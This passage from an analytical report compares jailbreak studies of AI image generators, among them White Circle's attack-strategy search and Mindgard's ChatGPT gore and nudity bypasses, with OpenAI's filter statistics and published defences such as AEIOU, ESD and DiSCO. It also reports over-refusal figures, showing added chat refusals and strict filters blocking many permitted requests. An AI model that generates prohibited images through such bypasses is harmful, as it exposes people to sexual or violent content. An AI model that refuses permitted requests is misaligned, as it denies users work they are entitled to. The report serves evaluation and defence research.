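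The innocent wording helps to explain why the checks on the request let it through. The user's text named no subject, so the violent and sexual content must have arisen later, either when the language model prepared the request or when the image model drew the picture. The wording doesn't explain why the check on the finished picture failed. That check should have recognised gore whatever the prompt, unless the pictures were within OpenAI's limits or close to them.

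Mindgard's finding shows that the weakness existed and that OpenAI's repairs were incomplete. Mindgard reported no success rate, so readers can't tell whether the prompt worked nearly every time or only rarely. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, thought more probing would probably produce worse material, but the company stopped because of what it had already seen.

Earlier in the year, Mindgard had reported a separate problem in *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), which describes a way to obtain sexualised pictures of fictitious and real people. Mindgard discovered the bypass on January 1, told OpenAI on January 28 and published it on February 19. According to Nairametrics, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers told the BBC they had found another method that still worked. In both cases OpenAI stopped one method while a related one still worked,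 as one would expect if it blocked particular wordings or steps without fixing the underlying weakness.

### From attack rates to ordinary use

EURweb points out that White Circle's percentages don't describe how likely everyday users are to encounter explicit images. Let *a* be the share of a service's pictures that come from attacks, *s* the success rate of those attacks per picture, and *b* the rate at which ordinary requests produce prohibited pictures by accident. Then

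share of prohibited pictures = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

White Circle measured something close to *s* for one method of attack, but it didn't measure *a* or *b*, which can matter far more. Suppose that one in a million of OpenAI's 4 billion images a week comes from an attack that works as well as White Circle's did on GPT-Image-2. That would be 4,000 tries a week, of which between 44 and 131 would succeed. If one in a million ordinary requests produced a prohibited image by accident, that would add about 4,000 prohibited images a week. Both one-in-a-million rates are invented, and each count changes in proportion to its rate.

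The success rate of a search also differs from how often a prompt works once someone has found it. White Circle's 13.33% includes the failed prompts, but an attacker can discard those and reuse or share the rest. Mindgard started from a prompt that was already circulating, so people who have never run a search could come across a variant of it. To estimate the harm from a shared prompt, researchers would have to run it many times and report how often it works.

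White Circle's results for the live services also lack a baseline of plain requests. This matters most for Leonardo.ai, where plain explicit requests might often have succeeded. On the stricter DALL·E 3, the three older attacks scored 0%, which suggests that the search made a difference there.

A low success rate shows only what one method achieved within a fixed number of calls, and a better search could achieve more on the same service. White Circle's nudity tests used text prompts, so they don't measure the risk from someone who uploads a photograph of a real person.

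### Testing a service that keeps changing

Providers can change the model, the filters or the rules at any time without telling users. *RISE* describes commercial safeguards as frequently updated and undisclosed. Some updates come with a new model name. TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* notes that Google moved Gemini accounts to Nano Banana 2.1. Anyone who repeated an old test in the app after that would have been testing a different model.

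Filter changes are harder to notice. In a Google developer forum thread, *Nano Banana is unusable because of the new safety filters*, a developer complains that a harmless prompt now fails, but can't tell when this began. The API returned an error code with no specific reason. This one complaint doesn't prove that Google had changed anything, but it shows how little information a user gets when a prompt fails.

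Such changes weaken the comparison between old and new models. The rates EURweb quotes for the older models match those in the preprint, so White Circle apparently didn't retest those models in October. If a filter shared by both generations had changed in the meantime, the new model would appear weaker or stronger than the old one for reasons unrelated to the model itself. Testing both on the same days, with the same strategies and number of calls, would remove most of this uncertainty, but this is possible only while the provider still offers the older model.

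Replication is also difficult because publishing a weakness can lead the company to fix it. White Circle shared its findings with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts, according to Infobae, and those laboratories may have blocked what it reported. If another team then fails to reproduce the 3.27%, the original figure may have been wrong, OpenAI may have fixed the weakness, or the team may have been less lucky in its search. A successful replication would be easier to interpret, since it would show that the weakness remained.

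White Circle is withholding its strategies and successful prompts, so only it can repeat the test exactly. Other researchers will have to run a new search and pay for thousands of calls.

Dmitrii Kharlapenko, a White Circle engineer and the first author of *RISE*, told Ars Technica that no agreed minimum standards exist for such tests. Shilov wants governments to require evaluations by independent third parties, a rule that could also bring business to security companies like his. Even without a common standard, testers could record the dates, model version and moderation setting, and publish the number of prompts and pictures behind each rate. They might also detect a hidden filter change, which those records wouldn't reveal, by repeating the same set of harmless and prohibited requests throughout the test. If the service's answers suddenly changed, the testers would know not to combine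 the results from before and after.

Frequent releases limit how long any result stays current. Images 2.5 was OpenAI's newest image release for only eight weeks, according to the dates in PCQuest. The 7.8% from the October retest may not apply to Images 2.6.

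## Developers' tests of their own safeguards

OpenAI tests its image generators with prompts written to provoke violations, and publishes some of the results. It can see the pictures its filters would have withheld, so it can measure how often each filter works. An outside tester such as White Circle usually learns only that no picture came back. However, OpenAI also writes the prompts, runs the grader and decides which figures to publish.

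### Where the two filters overlap

In the Images 2.0 test, the standard mode produced one picture for each of 3,112 prompts, and the automated grader flagged 685 of the pictures as breaking the rules. OpenAI checked how many of the 685 each filter would have caught on its own. The output filter, which the company calls the image layer, caught 598 (87.3%), and the prompt filter caught 529 (77.2%). At least one of the two caught 658 (96.1%).

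From these totals, the number that both filters caught is 598 + 529 − 658 = 469. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Prompt filter caught | Prompt filter missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Output filter missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

If the errors of the two filters were unrelated, the share of prohibited pictures that at least one of them caught would be

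1 − (87/685) × (156/685) = 97.1%

If the two filters' misses were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both, but 27 did. This suggests that the filters miss the same pictures slightly more often than chance would predict, but the evidence is weak, since unrelated filters would produce a gap of this size about one time in 20.

The output filter missed 60 of 529 pictures (11.3%) when the prompt filter had caught the request, and 27 of 156 (17.3%) when the prompt filter had missed it. Some overlap between the two filters' misses would be unsurprising, because an ambiguously worded request may also produce an ambiguous picture. The overlap makes the filters less useful against someone who has learned to get past the prompt filter. An attacker who sent only prompts like those 156 would get about one in six prohibited pictures through, compared with one in 25 for the whole test.

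Both filters did worse in the thinking mode, which is meant to turn prohibited requests into safe pictures. The output filter caught 357 of 464 prohibited pictures (76.9%), and the prompt filter caught 222 (47.8%). Fifty-eight pictures got past both filters, close to the 56 expected if their errors were unrelated.

The thinking mode probably avoids the most obvious violations, so the pictures left for the filters come from requests that are harder to recognise. The lower catch rates therefore don't mean that the filters were weaker. The next table shows the share of all pictures that would have been both prohibited and visible to the user with different filters switched on.

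| Filters in use | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt filter only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Output filter only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The thinking mode keeps an advantage when only one filter is on, but almost none when both are. Its figures are also less certain than if each of the 6,944 pictures had come from a different prompt. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts more than once, so a single prompt could account for several violations.

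All of these numbers depend on the grader. Taking the consensus of its ten judgements removes random mistakes but not a mistake that it makes every time. If the grader and the filters miss the same kinds of prohibited pictures, some will get through without being counted. For example, if the grader overlooked 5% of all violations, or 36 pictures, and the filters also missed half of those, 45 prohibited pictures would have got through instead of 27, or 1.4% of all pictures.

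### Sexual content in the Images 2.5 test

For Images 2.5, OpenAI classifies each prompt's outcome as a safe picture, a block or a prohibited picture shown to the user. It no longer gives separate results for the two filters. It ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. The results for sexual and violent content were as follows.

| Prompts | Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
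|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual | Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Violence and gore | Images 2.5 Flare | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% |
| Violence and gore | Images 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% |

Sunburst's reported failure rate for sexual content is about a quarter of Images 2.0's, and Flare's is about half, but these differences may rest on only a few failures. OpenAI doesn't state how many sexual prompts it used. The smallest set that fits its rounded percentages is 193 prompts, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. A set twice as large with twice as many failures would fit equally well.

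If there were 193 prompts, the 95% interval for Flare runs from about 0.1% to 3.7%, and the one for Images 2.0 from about 0.6% to 5.2%. The intervals overlap so much that the test can't establish which model is safer.

OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which suits this design because every model received the same prompts. The test ignores prompts on which two models had the same result and counts only those on which one failed and the other didn't. If the models are equally safe, each such prompt is like a coin toss. With *k* of these prompts, all in favour of the same model, the two-sided probability of the result is

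2 × (1/2)*ᵏ*

This falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only when *k* is at least 6. Images 2.0 failed on only four prompts, so even a new model with no failures would not have shown a statistically significant improvement. A new model would have had to fail on at least ten prompts (5.2%) to show a significant decline. OpenAI accordingly reports no significant difference in the share of prohibited pictures shown, for sexual content or any other category.

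Most violent prompts led to a safe picture, whereas OpenAI's filters blocked well over 80% of the sexual ones. Protection against sexual pictures therefore depends heavily on the filters, and if a new wording gets past them, there may be little else to stop the model from producing such a picture.

The filters blocked fewer prompts for violence than for sexual content. Of Flare's violence tests that ended in either a block or an unsafe picture, about one in seven gave the user an unsafe picture, compared with about one in 80 for sexual content. The filters' true miss rates may be higher, because OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked even if the picture would have been harmless.

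### Why results from different releases don't line up

The latest test, for Images 2.6, used 3,077 prompts. According to Arab48, prohibited pictures got past the safeguards for 1.72% of prompts with Sunburst (about 53) and 2.14% with Flare (about 66). Compared with the overall results from the earlier tests, these rates look like a steady decline in safety.

| Test | Model | Prohibited pictures not blocked |
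|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | Images 2.0, standard mode | 0.87% |
| Images 2.5 | Images 2.0 | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 | Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% |
| Images 2.6 | Images 2.6 Sunburst | 1.72% |
| Images 2.6 | Images 2.6 Flare | 2.14% |

But the rate for Images 2.0 almost doubled between the first test and the second, although OpenAI presents it as the same model. If both tests used around 3,000 prompts, chance probably doesn't explain the increase. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the filters. The company says it now judges the harm an output could really do instead of matching pictures against a list of prohibited categories, and this change could raise or lower the rate.

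Results are therefore reliably comparable only within one test, and the Images 2.6 test showed no significant overall change from 2.5. The totals also cover all of OpenAI's policy categories, so safeguards against sexual content could have improved or worsened without changing the totals much. Including the same reference model in every test would show how much harder or easier each new test was. OpenAI could have done this by running Images 2.0 again alongside 2.6.

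### What Google publishes

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, lists safety tests that include automated and human evaluations during training, attacks by specialist teams, and assessments by staff outside the group that developed the model. The card gives detailed scores for picture quality, with margins of error, but no rate for prohibited pictures. Google DeepMind presumably has such rates, because it says it works to reduce false positives and negatives in its automated evaluations.

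Google publishes test results for ShieldGemma 2, an image safety classifier that anyone can download. The *ShieldGemma model card* describes tests on external data and on Google's own synthetic data. These tests measure how well the classifier sorts images, so they don't show what Nano Banana lets through.

Outsiders can run their own fixed test sets on Google's models, but the results are hard to compare with those OpenAI reports for its own. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro, an earlier Google model, and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on T2ISafety, a public benchmark. OpenAI's models score around 98% to 99% on OpenAI's tests, but those tests use different prompts and a different judge, so the gap doesn't measure the difference in safety. Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 also lost many points on "disturbing" content, which is not one of OpenAI's named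 categories.

XSafeAI also found that the two models reached their scores in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter prompts to make the picture safer, while Seedream either blocked a request or produced something highly toxic. A single safe rate doesn't show this difference, which affects what an attacker gets after passing the filter.

### The price of more refusals

A safe rate also doesn't show how often a service refuses harmless requests. OpenAI measured both safety and mistaken refusals in 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o. It compared a system that used only prompt and output filters with one in which the chat model could also refuse. On conversations collected from outside testers, letting the chat model refuse raised the share of results without a violation from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests handled correctly from 94.1% to 85.6%.

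The next table shows these scores as error rates and includes the other tests. An arrow leads from the rate with filters alone to the rate with both filters and chat refusals.

| Test prompts | Violations | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| From outside testers, all categories | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Generated automatically, all categories | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |
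| Erotic, from outside testers | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Erotic, generated automatically | 1.0% → 0.8% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful, from outside testers | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful, generated automatically | 4.1% → 3.2% | 11.1% → 17.9% |

In the first row, violations fell by 1.6 percentage points and over-refusals rose by 8.5 points. If the test had equal numbers of prohibited and permitted requests, the system wrongly refused about five more requests for every violation it prevented. OpenAI doesn't report the actual proportions, and in ordinary use permitted requests far outnumber prohibited ones.

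The chat model's refusals prevented about three violations among 364 erotic examples from outside testers. For violent, abusive and hateful pictures, refusals prevented far more violations but also blocked a larger share of permitted requests, about one in five. OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional contexts, and acknowledged that the boundary was hard to draw. For example, a chat model that refuses every request mentioning a wound will block some gore but also many paintings of battles.

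For the prompts based on real-world use, however, refusals made almost no difference to either error rate, perhaps because these requests seldom had the signs of an attack that make a chat model refuse. The violation rate, about 7%, was higher than for the deliberate attacks, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The company chose examples from across its safety categories, so everyday requests such as birthday cards were probably rare.

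OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not report how often the systems refuse permitted requests. Some evidence suggests that the company did not simply add more blocks in Images 2.5. On the same provocative prompts, the share it blocked fell from 23.1% for Images 2.0 to 21.9% for Sunburst and 19.2% for Flare, while the share of safe pictures rose. But the prompts were all meant to cause violations, so these figures are little evidence of how often innocent requests are refused.

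### Why White Circle found the opposite

In OpenAI's test, Flare showed prohibited sexual pictures half as often as Images 2.0. In White Circle's test, attacks succeeded more often against Flare (7.8%) than against the older model (3.3%), according to EURweb. Both results can be correct because the two tests measure different things.

OpenAI uses a fixed test set. If a share *qᵢ* of its prompts has wording of kind *i*, and such prompts fail at a rate *rᵢ*, the test measures the average

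*q*₁*r*₁ + *q*₂*r*₂ + … + *qₙrₙ*

White Circle's adaptive test concentrates on the most successful strategies, so its rate is closer to the largest *rᵢ* that its search can find.

A hypothetical service receives prompts worded in ten equally common ways. Its developer releases a new version that handles nine of them better and the tenth worse.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for each of the nine kinds | 2% | 1% |
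| Failure rate for the tenth kind | 3% | 8% |
| Average over all ten, as in a fixed test | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Worst kind, as in a successful search | 3% | 8% |

Both results are correct. The service did better on the fixed test, but the search shows that it has become easier to attack. The fixed test includes the new weakness, but averaging dilutes it. If the developer's list had left out the tenth kind, the average would have fallen from 2% to 1%.

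Blocking known attacks can widen the gap between a safeguard's test score and the protection it provides. If a developer adds known attack prompts to its test set and also blocks them, its score rises even when close variants still work. Small changes in wording got past OpenAI's first block on the ChatGPT prompt that Mindgard reported, according to IBTimes UK. There is no evidence that OpenAI tuned its filters to its own test prompts, but some influence would be hard to avoid because engineers work on the failures they know about.

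Developers can also turn an adaptive test into a fixed one. For GPT-4o, OpenAI let outside testers develop their own ways around the safeguards, then converted thousands of their conversations into an automated test. The testers could adapt their attacks to the system's responses, but the automated test only replays attacks they thought worth trying on the system as it was then.

#### Could it just be chance?

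OpenAI's sample was so small that Flare could have had fewer failures by chance even if it was more likely to fail on those prompts. If there were 193 prompts, Images 2.0 failed four times and Flare twice. White Circle found that Flare failed 2.4 times as often. If that ratio also held for OpenAI's prompts and the failures were independent, Flare would still have had two or fewer of the six failures about 7% of the time. If White Circle's new figure comes from the judge alone, the increase is only 54% and the probability rises to about 17%. Chance could therefore explain the conflict, but a real difference between the tests is more likely.

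#### Differences in counting and content

White Circle tried each prompt three times, while OpenAI recorded one outcome per prompt. With three independent tries, OpenAI's rates for sexual content would rise to about 3.1% for Flare and 6.1% for Images 2.0. This adjustment narrows the gap between the two sets of figures, but it can't change how the models rank.

The tests also covered different content. *RISE* used female nudity for its main comparison because every service in the study prohibits it. OpenAI doesn't define its sexual category in the card, but that category is probably broader. Flare could therefore have become better at blocking some kinds of sexual images while becoming worse at blocking nudity.

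The safeguards in the two tests may also have differed. OpenAI limits its findings to the model and safeguards it evaluated, and doesn't state whether the prompts went through ChatGPT or the API. White Circle used the API for its original tests. If OpenAI's test included a check by the chat model that API users don't face, its rates would be lower. But the check would explain a difference between old and new models only if it had changed as well.

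#### What could settle it

Watson reported White Circle's suggestion that newer models may be better at following unusual instructions. OpenAI's results do not support this for the prompts on its list. Flare produced a safe picture for 14.5% of the sexual prompts and Images 2.0 for 10.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The list may contain few of the unusual instructions White Circle had in mind.

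A direct check would exchange the prompts. White Circle could search for successful prompts on Images 2.0 and on Flare, then run both collections unchanged on both models:

- If Flare fails more often on both collections, it is weaker in general, and OpenAI's list missed this or was too short to show it.
- If each model fails mainly on the prompts found on it, the models have different weaknesses. The comparison then depends on how well the search did on each.
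- If Images 2.0 fails more often on both, the October result probably came from a better search, and Flare is not the weaker model.

The experiment needs equal searches on both models and fresh runs of each prompt. A search selects prompts partly because they happened to succeed, so reusing its results would make the model it was not run on look safer by comparison.

If OpenAI also examined the images its filters withheld, it could tell whether Flare generates more nudity, which would call for more training, or whether the filter misses more of it, which would call for a better filter.

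White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, objects that AI laboratories evaluate their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards, according to Infobae. The cards support his objection on one practical point, since OpenAI has not released its prompts and nobody else can repeat its tests. Publishing the prompts would help attackers and would let any developer block those exact wordings. An independent tester could avoid both problems by keeping a private set of prompts for comparing releases and searching for new attacks on each model.

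## Experiments with defences

Most experiments test a defence by running an open model with and without it on a fixed set of released attack prompts. A few rerun the attack's search for prompts against the defended model, which gives better evidence of how well the defence would resist attack.

### Filters that read the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a blacklist of forbidden words and phrases, which *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* describes as common in commercial image generators. A list that contains "naked" blocks a request for a naked mole-rat and lets through any indecent request that avoids the listed words.

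A classifier scores the whole sentence, so it can learn from labelled examples that "naked" means something different in front of "mole-rat".

In *AEIOU*, Wang and colleagues compared their own detector with eight existing filters on more than 30,000 prompts. The harmless prompts were photo captions from COCO, a public image collection. The table shows their detector and five of the existing filters.

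| Filter | NSFW prompts caught | Harmless captions blocked | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 29.8% | 0.1% | 1,288 ms |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 47.6% | 1.2% | 923 ms |
| Latent Guard | 50.2% | 14.0% | 168 ms |
| GuardT2I | 71.0% | 7.8% | 352 ms |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 73.3% | 35.3% | 9 ms |
| AEIOU | 98.3% | 0.9% | 0.6 ms |

The filters that caught more NSFW prompts mostly blocked more harmless ones too, so the first column alone is misleading. With every filter set to block 1% of the captions, GuardT2I caught only 35% of the NSFW prompts, OpenAI's service 50% and AEIOU 98%. The times for the two commercial services presumably include network delay. None of these filters affects the quality of the pictures it lets through.

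OpenAI's service did worst on I2P, the collection of users' prompts, where it caught at most 6%. It may have been right to pass some of the rest, because the annotators who relabelled I2P for *JailbreakDiffBench* judged 36% of its prompts safe or irrelevant. AEIOU flagged about 97% or more of the same collection, so it must have flagged roughly nine in ten of the prompts those annotators judged safe or irrelevant, though some of these may still lead to prohibited pictures.

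### Detectors inside the text encoder

AEIOU adds so little delay because it works on signals that the generator's text encoder produces anyway. The encoder processes a prompt in layers, each with several attention heads that collect different information from the tokens. It then mixes the heads' outputs, which can cause a sign of nudity to get lost among the harmless details of a long prompt. AEIOU therefore examines each head's output before the mixing.

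To set up the detector, Wang and colleagues ran labelled prompts through the encoder and recorded each head's output as a vector. For every head, they calculated the direction that best separates the two groups:

*u* = *S*⁻¹ (mean of NSFW prompts − mean of harmless prompts)

Here *S* measures how widely the prompts in each group scatter around their own mean, so the formula gives less weight to directions in which prompts vary a lot within a group. For a new prompt, the detector measures how far each head's output extends in that head's direction *u* and averages the results. If three heads gave 1.8, 0.6 and −0.3, the score would be 0.7. The threshold is close to zero, so the detector would block this prompt.

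With only five harmless and five NSFW prompts for training, the detector already classified 95.8% of the test prompts correctly. Perhaps NSFW meaning stands out that clearly in the encoder, but a detector could score well partly by recognising style, since COCO captions plainly describe photographs and many I2P prompts read like instructions to an artist. Wang and colleagues had also removed every caption that contained a sensitive word, so the false-alarm rate of 0.9% doesn't cover requests for swimwear or battle scenes, which a filter is most likely to misjudge.

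#### Attacks that could respond to the detector

Wang and colleagues also ran two attacks that searched for successful prompts against the defended model, with 100 target requests each. One was a version of SneakyPrompt that could only send prompts and see the results. The other, based on MMA-Diffusion, used a copy of the text encoder and knowledge of how AEIOU worked. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, and three people judged the pictures. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) is a version of the model retrained not to draw nudity.

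| Defence | Success with queries only | Success with a copy of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 46% | 75% |
| ESD | 5% | 10% |
| AEIOU | 0% | 28% |
| AEIOU, retrained on 25 successful attack prompts | 0% | 6% |
| AEIOU and ESD together | 0% | 0% |

Zero successes in 100 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The result also depends on the choice of attack. Wang and colleagues explain that SneakyPrompt replaces only a few tokens, so the detector can still find the request's overall meaning. An attack that rewrites whole sentences would have been a harder test. SneakyPrompt is also a fairly weak test because it had no success on DALL·E 3, where White Circle's strategy search succeeded.

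The 28% matters most to services built on open models, because anyone can download the encoders of the Stable Diffusion family. ESD did better than AEIOU against this attack, and the two together stopped all 100 attacks. If the two defences had failed independently, about 4 attacks should have succeeded.

AEIOU can also show a user which words caused a block. Deleting the words it identified from 100 prompts reduced the number of NSFW pictures from 87 to 5. Such explanations would help an honest user rephrase a request, but they would also give an attacker far more information than a plain refusal does. The query-only attack was apparently run without them.

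### Removing a concept from the generator

ESD changes what the model draws instead of deciding which prompts it may see. As described at the beginning, a diffusion model estimates the noise in a picture and normally exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. ESD retrains the model so that its estimate for a chosen concept, such as nudity, moves in the opposite direction:

new estimate(nudity) = estimate(empty) − η × [estimate(nudity) − estimate(empty)]

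The estimates on the right come from the original model, and η sets the strength of the steering. After this training, a prompt for nudity steers the picture away from nudity. The retrained model takes no longer than the original to produce a picture.

Other methods have the same goal. RECE edits the weights through which the prompt's words influence the picture. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts an "unsafe" direction at every step, which requires a third noise estimate in addition to the usual two. SAFREE also needs no retraining and moves the prompt's vectors away from unsafe concepts.

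In *DiSCO*, Zhang and colleagues tested all four on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same 1,439 prompts from four published attacks. The table shows the share of prompts for which NudeNet detected nudity. The row for all prompts is calculated as the average of the other rows, weighted by the number of prompts from each attack.

| Attack (number of prompts) | No defence | SLD, strongest setting | SAFREE | RECE | ESD |
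|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell (95) | 89.5% | 72.6% | 52.6% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk (81) | 67.9% | 30.9% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion (812) | 76.7% | 52.5% | 33.6% | 32.0% | 6.2% |
| P4D (451) | 34.1% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Average of the four attacks | 67.1% | 40.7% | 28.3% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| All prompts together | 64% | 38% | 25% | 20% | 7% |

RECE almost eliminated the Ring-A-Bell successes but let through a third of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. ESD was weaker against Ring-A-Bell than against MMA-Diffusion, though the gap was smaller. If only one of these attacks had been tested, the choice of attack would have determined which defence looked better. RECE and ESD look equally good when their failure rates are averaged across attacks, but RECE failed three times as often over all the prompts, because more than half of the prompts came from MMA-Diffusion.

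Plain requests are a much easier test. On 181 explicit prompts that GPT-4 had written, without any attack, ESD left one picture with nudity.

The order of the defences changed again on ordinary I2P prompts, where the strongest setting of SLD had the lowest rate of unsafe pictures, 9.8% on average over seven kinds of harm. The other three had rates of 28% to 36%. The pictures were classified by Q16, which wrongly flagged many acceptable pictures in White Circle's check, so the exact rates are doubtful. But Q16's errors alone probably don't explain such a large reversal. SLD steers away from a broad range of unsafe concepts, which helps with ordinary prompts but can fail when an attack expresses the concept in an unexpected way. The two methods that edit weights remove their target more thoroughly but leave other content alone. With ESD, for example, Q16 flagged 15% of the pictures from sexual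 prompts and 39% of those from violent ones.

None of these methods refuses a request, but they can damage harmless pictures, because ordinary portraits share features with nude figures. Researchers usually measure the damage with the CLIP score, which compares the vector of a picture with that of its caption. On harmless captions in the *DiSCO* experiment, the score fell from 26.5 to 24.5 with SLD at its strongest setting and to 25.7 with each of the other three methods. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang and colleagues found similar losses with a much larger set of captions, about 6% for the strongest SLD setting and 2% for ESD. The weakest SLD setting did not lower the score in that experiment, but it removed at most 14% of the nudity.

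Filtering the training data is a related approach. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was retrained on a filtered collection, scored practically the same as version 1.4 on harmless captions and produced 48% to 66% less detected nudity on the prompt collections in *Disciplined Diffusion*. Some nudity remained, so a developer who filters the training data would still need other safeguards.

### Repairing a picture instead of refusing

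When a service blocks a request, an honest user gets no picture and an attacker learns that the wording failed. Two recent defences return a modified picture instead.

After NudeNet flags a picture, DiSCO uses a language model to propose words to add to the end of the prompt, and makes a rough picture for each proposal. It compares these with 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures from the same generator, which people have labelled, and keeps the four prompts whose pictures look most like the safe ones and least like the unsafe ones. It repeats this until it has added twelve tokens. Like an attacker, it needs only prompts and results, so it also works with a generator whose weights are secret.

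On undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, DiSCO lowered the average success rate of the four attacks from 67.1% to 46.2%. When added to another defence, it cut the rate by a larger proportion, from 11.7% to 4.8% with ESD and from 12.7% to 4.0% with RECE. In a separate test with 340 prompts whose first picture was unsafe, DiSCO repaired 37% of the pictures and adding random words repaired 27%, so much of the improvement didn't depend on DiSCO's search.

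These figures also understate how many attacks the same tools could stop. NudeNet has already flagged the picture when DiSCO starts, so the service could withhold it, and NudeNet would then count no successes at all. The benefit of DiSCO is that more users get an acceptable picture. The service still needs to block any pictures DiSCO fails to repair, and those NudeNet misses are neither repaired nor counted.

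The repair is slow because each one requires generating 180 rough pictures with four denoising steps each, or 720 steps in total. If a normal picture takes 50 steps, a repair takes about as much computation as 14 normal pictures, though only flagged prompts are repaired. The added words sometimes introduce something the user never mentioned, such as the Minions, cartoon characters that evidently appear often in the training data.

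#### Blurring part of the picture

Disciplined Diffusion doesn't retrain the generator either. Its first step is to reshape the prompt's vector with a small network and compare the result with the nearest stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts. This makes an attack prompt harder to construct, because it has to resemble a whole group of harmless examples rather than stay just far enough from a forbidden concept.

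If the prompt looks harmful, the system generates a provisional picture that the user doesn't see. It divides the picture into a grid, disturbs one square at a time and measures how much less the result resembles the harmful examples. The squares that make the most difference probably contain the harmful content, so the system blurs them and returns the rest unchanged.

According to Zhang and colleagues, this removed 96.7% to 99.7% of detected nudity on four prompt collections. ESD removed 64% to 85%, and SafeGen, which alters the layers that relate parts of a picture to each other, removed 93% to 99%. The score on harmless captions fell only from 24.56 to 24.45.

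The paper's other results make the figures near 100% hard to accept as they stand:

- On one set of SneakyPrompt's prompts, the main comparison gives a removal rate of 99.5%, but a later test of the complete system gives 92.8%.
- Stable Diffusion's own image filter still counted 14% to 20% of the attack prompts as harmful after the treatment.
- The system flagged about 99% of SneakyPrompt's prompts, yet a version that blocked every flagged prompt removed only 74.5% of the nudity. Blocking nearly all the prompts should have removed nearly all of it.
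- The method blurs parts of a picture, but the paper describes its examples as new compositions with clothed figures.

The first discrepancy also affects the advice on combining defences. Adding ESD gave a removal rate of 95.8%, which is worse than the system alone if its own rate is 99.5% but better if it is 92.8%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the added delay is small but give no timings. A grid of 8 by 8 squares would need 64 extra conversions from the model's internal format to a picture, each requiring much less computation than generating a picture. They also don't report how often the system flags harmless prompts, although a false alarm blurs only a patch of the picture.

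The experiment didn't test whether withholding the pass-or-block signal hinders attackers, because it used finished prompts that weren't revised in response to feedback. An attacker who receives a picture with a blurred patch can guess that the picture triggered the defence and see which part triggered it. A smoother repair might hide this better.

### Output filters that reason about the picture

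The output filter supplied with Stable Diffusion turns the finished picture into a vector and blocks it if that vector is too close to the vector for any of a fixed set of concepts. A safety reasoning model that handles images can instead assess whether a nude figure is a marble statue, or whether red liquid on a kitchen floor is tomato sauce.

Filters that look for one concept at a time may miss harm that arises from a combination. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) describes a test of eight output filters and moderation models, including LLaVA-Guard, which uses a language model to examine pictures. The test uses about 5,800 prompts that combine concepts, 500 harmless combinations and 11,600 single-concept prompts. The harmless combinations serve as a control, because a filter that blocks every crowded picture would otherwise appear to detect harmful combinations.

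The better filters of this kind catch most violations when nobody is attacking them, as GPT-4o did in *JailbreakDiffBench*. The evidence from adaptive tests is less direct. White Circle's search got some pictures past OpenAI's moderation service even at a very strict setting, but that service gives scores rather than reasons.

An output filter doesn't change the picture's quality, but it uses time and computing power because the service has to generate the whole picture before it can reject it. A large judging model adds a further delay. Running a lightweight prompt filter first saves some of this time and computing power, but adds mistaken refusals of its own.

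### What stricter filters do to permitted requests

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured mistaken refusals on commercial services and one open model. They had a language model write prompts that sound risky but ask for nothing prohibited, and then turn these into harmful versions. The next table gives the share of permitted requests that each system refused and the share of harmful requests that it handled safely, by refusing or returning a harmless picture.

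| System | Permitted sexual-content prompts refused | Harmful ones handled safely | Permitted violence prompts refused | Harmful ones handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68.0% | 100% | 32.5% | 69.0% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 34.0% | 99.5% | 15.0% | 64.0% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% | 34.0% | 77.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 62.0% | 100% | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its image filter | 7.5% | 39.7% | 1.5% | 18.5% |

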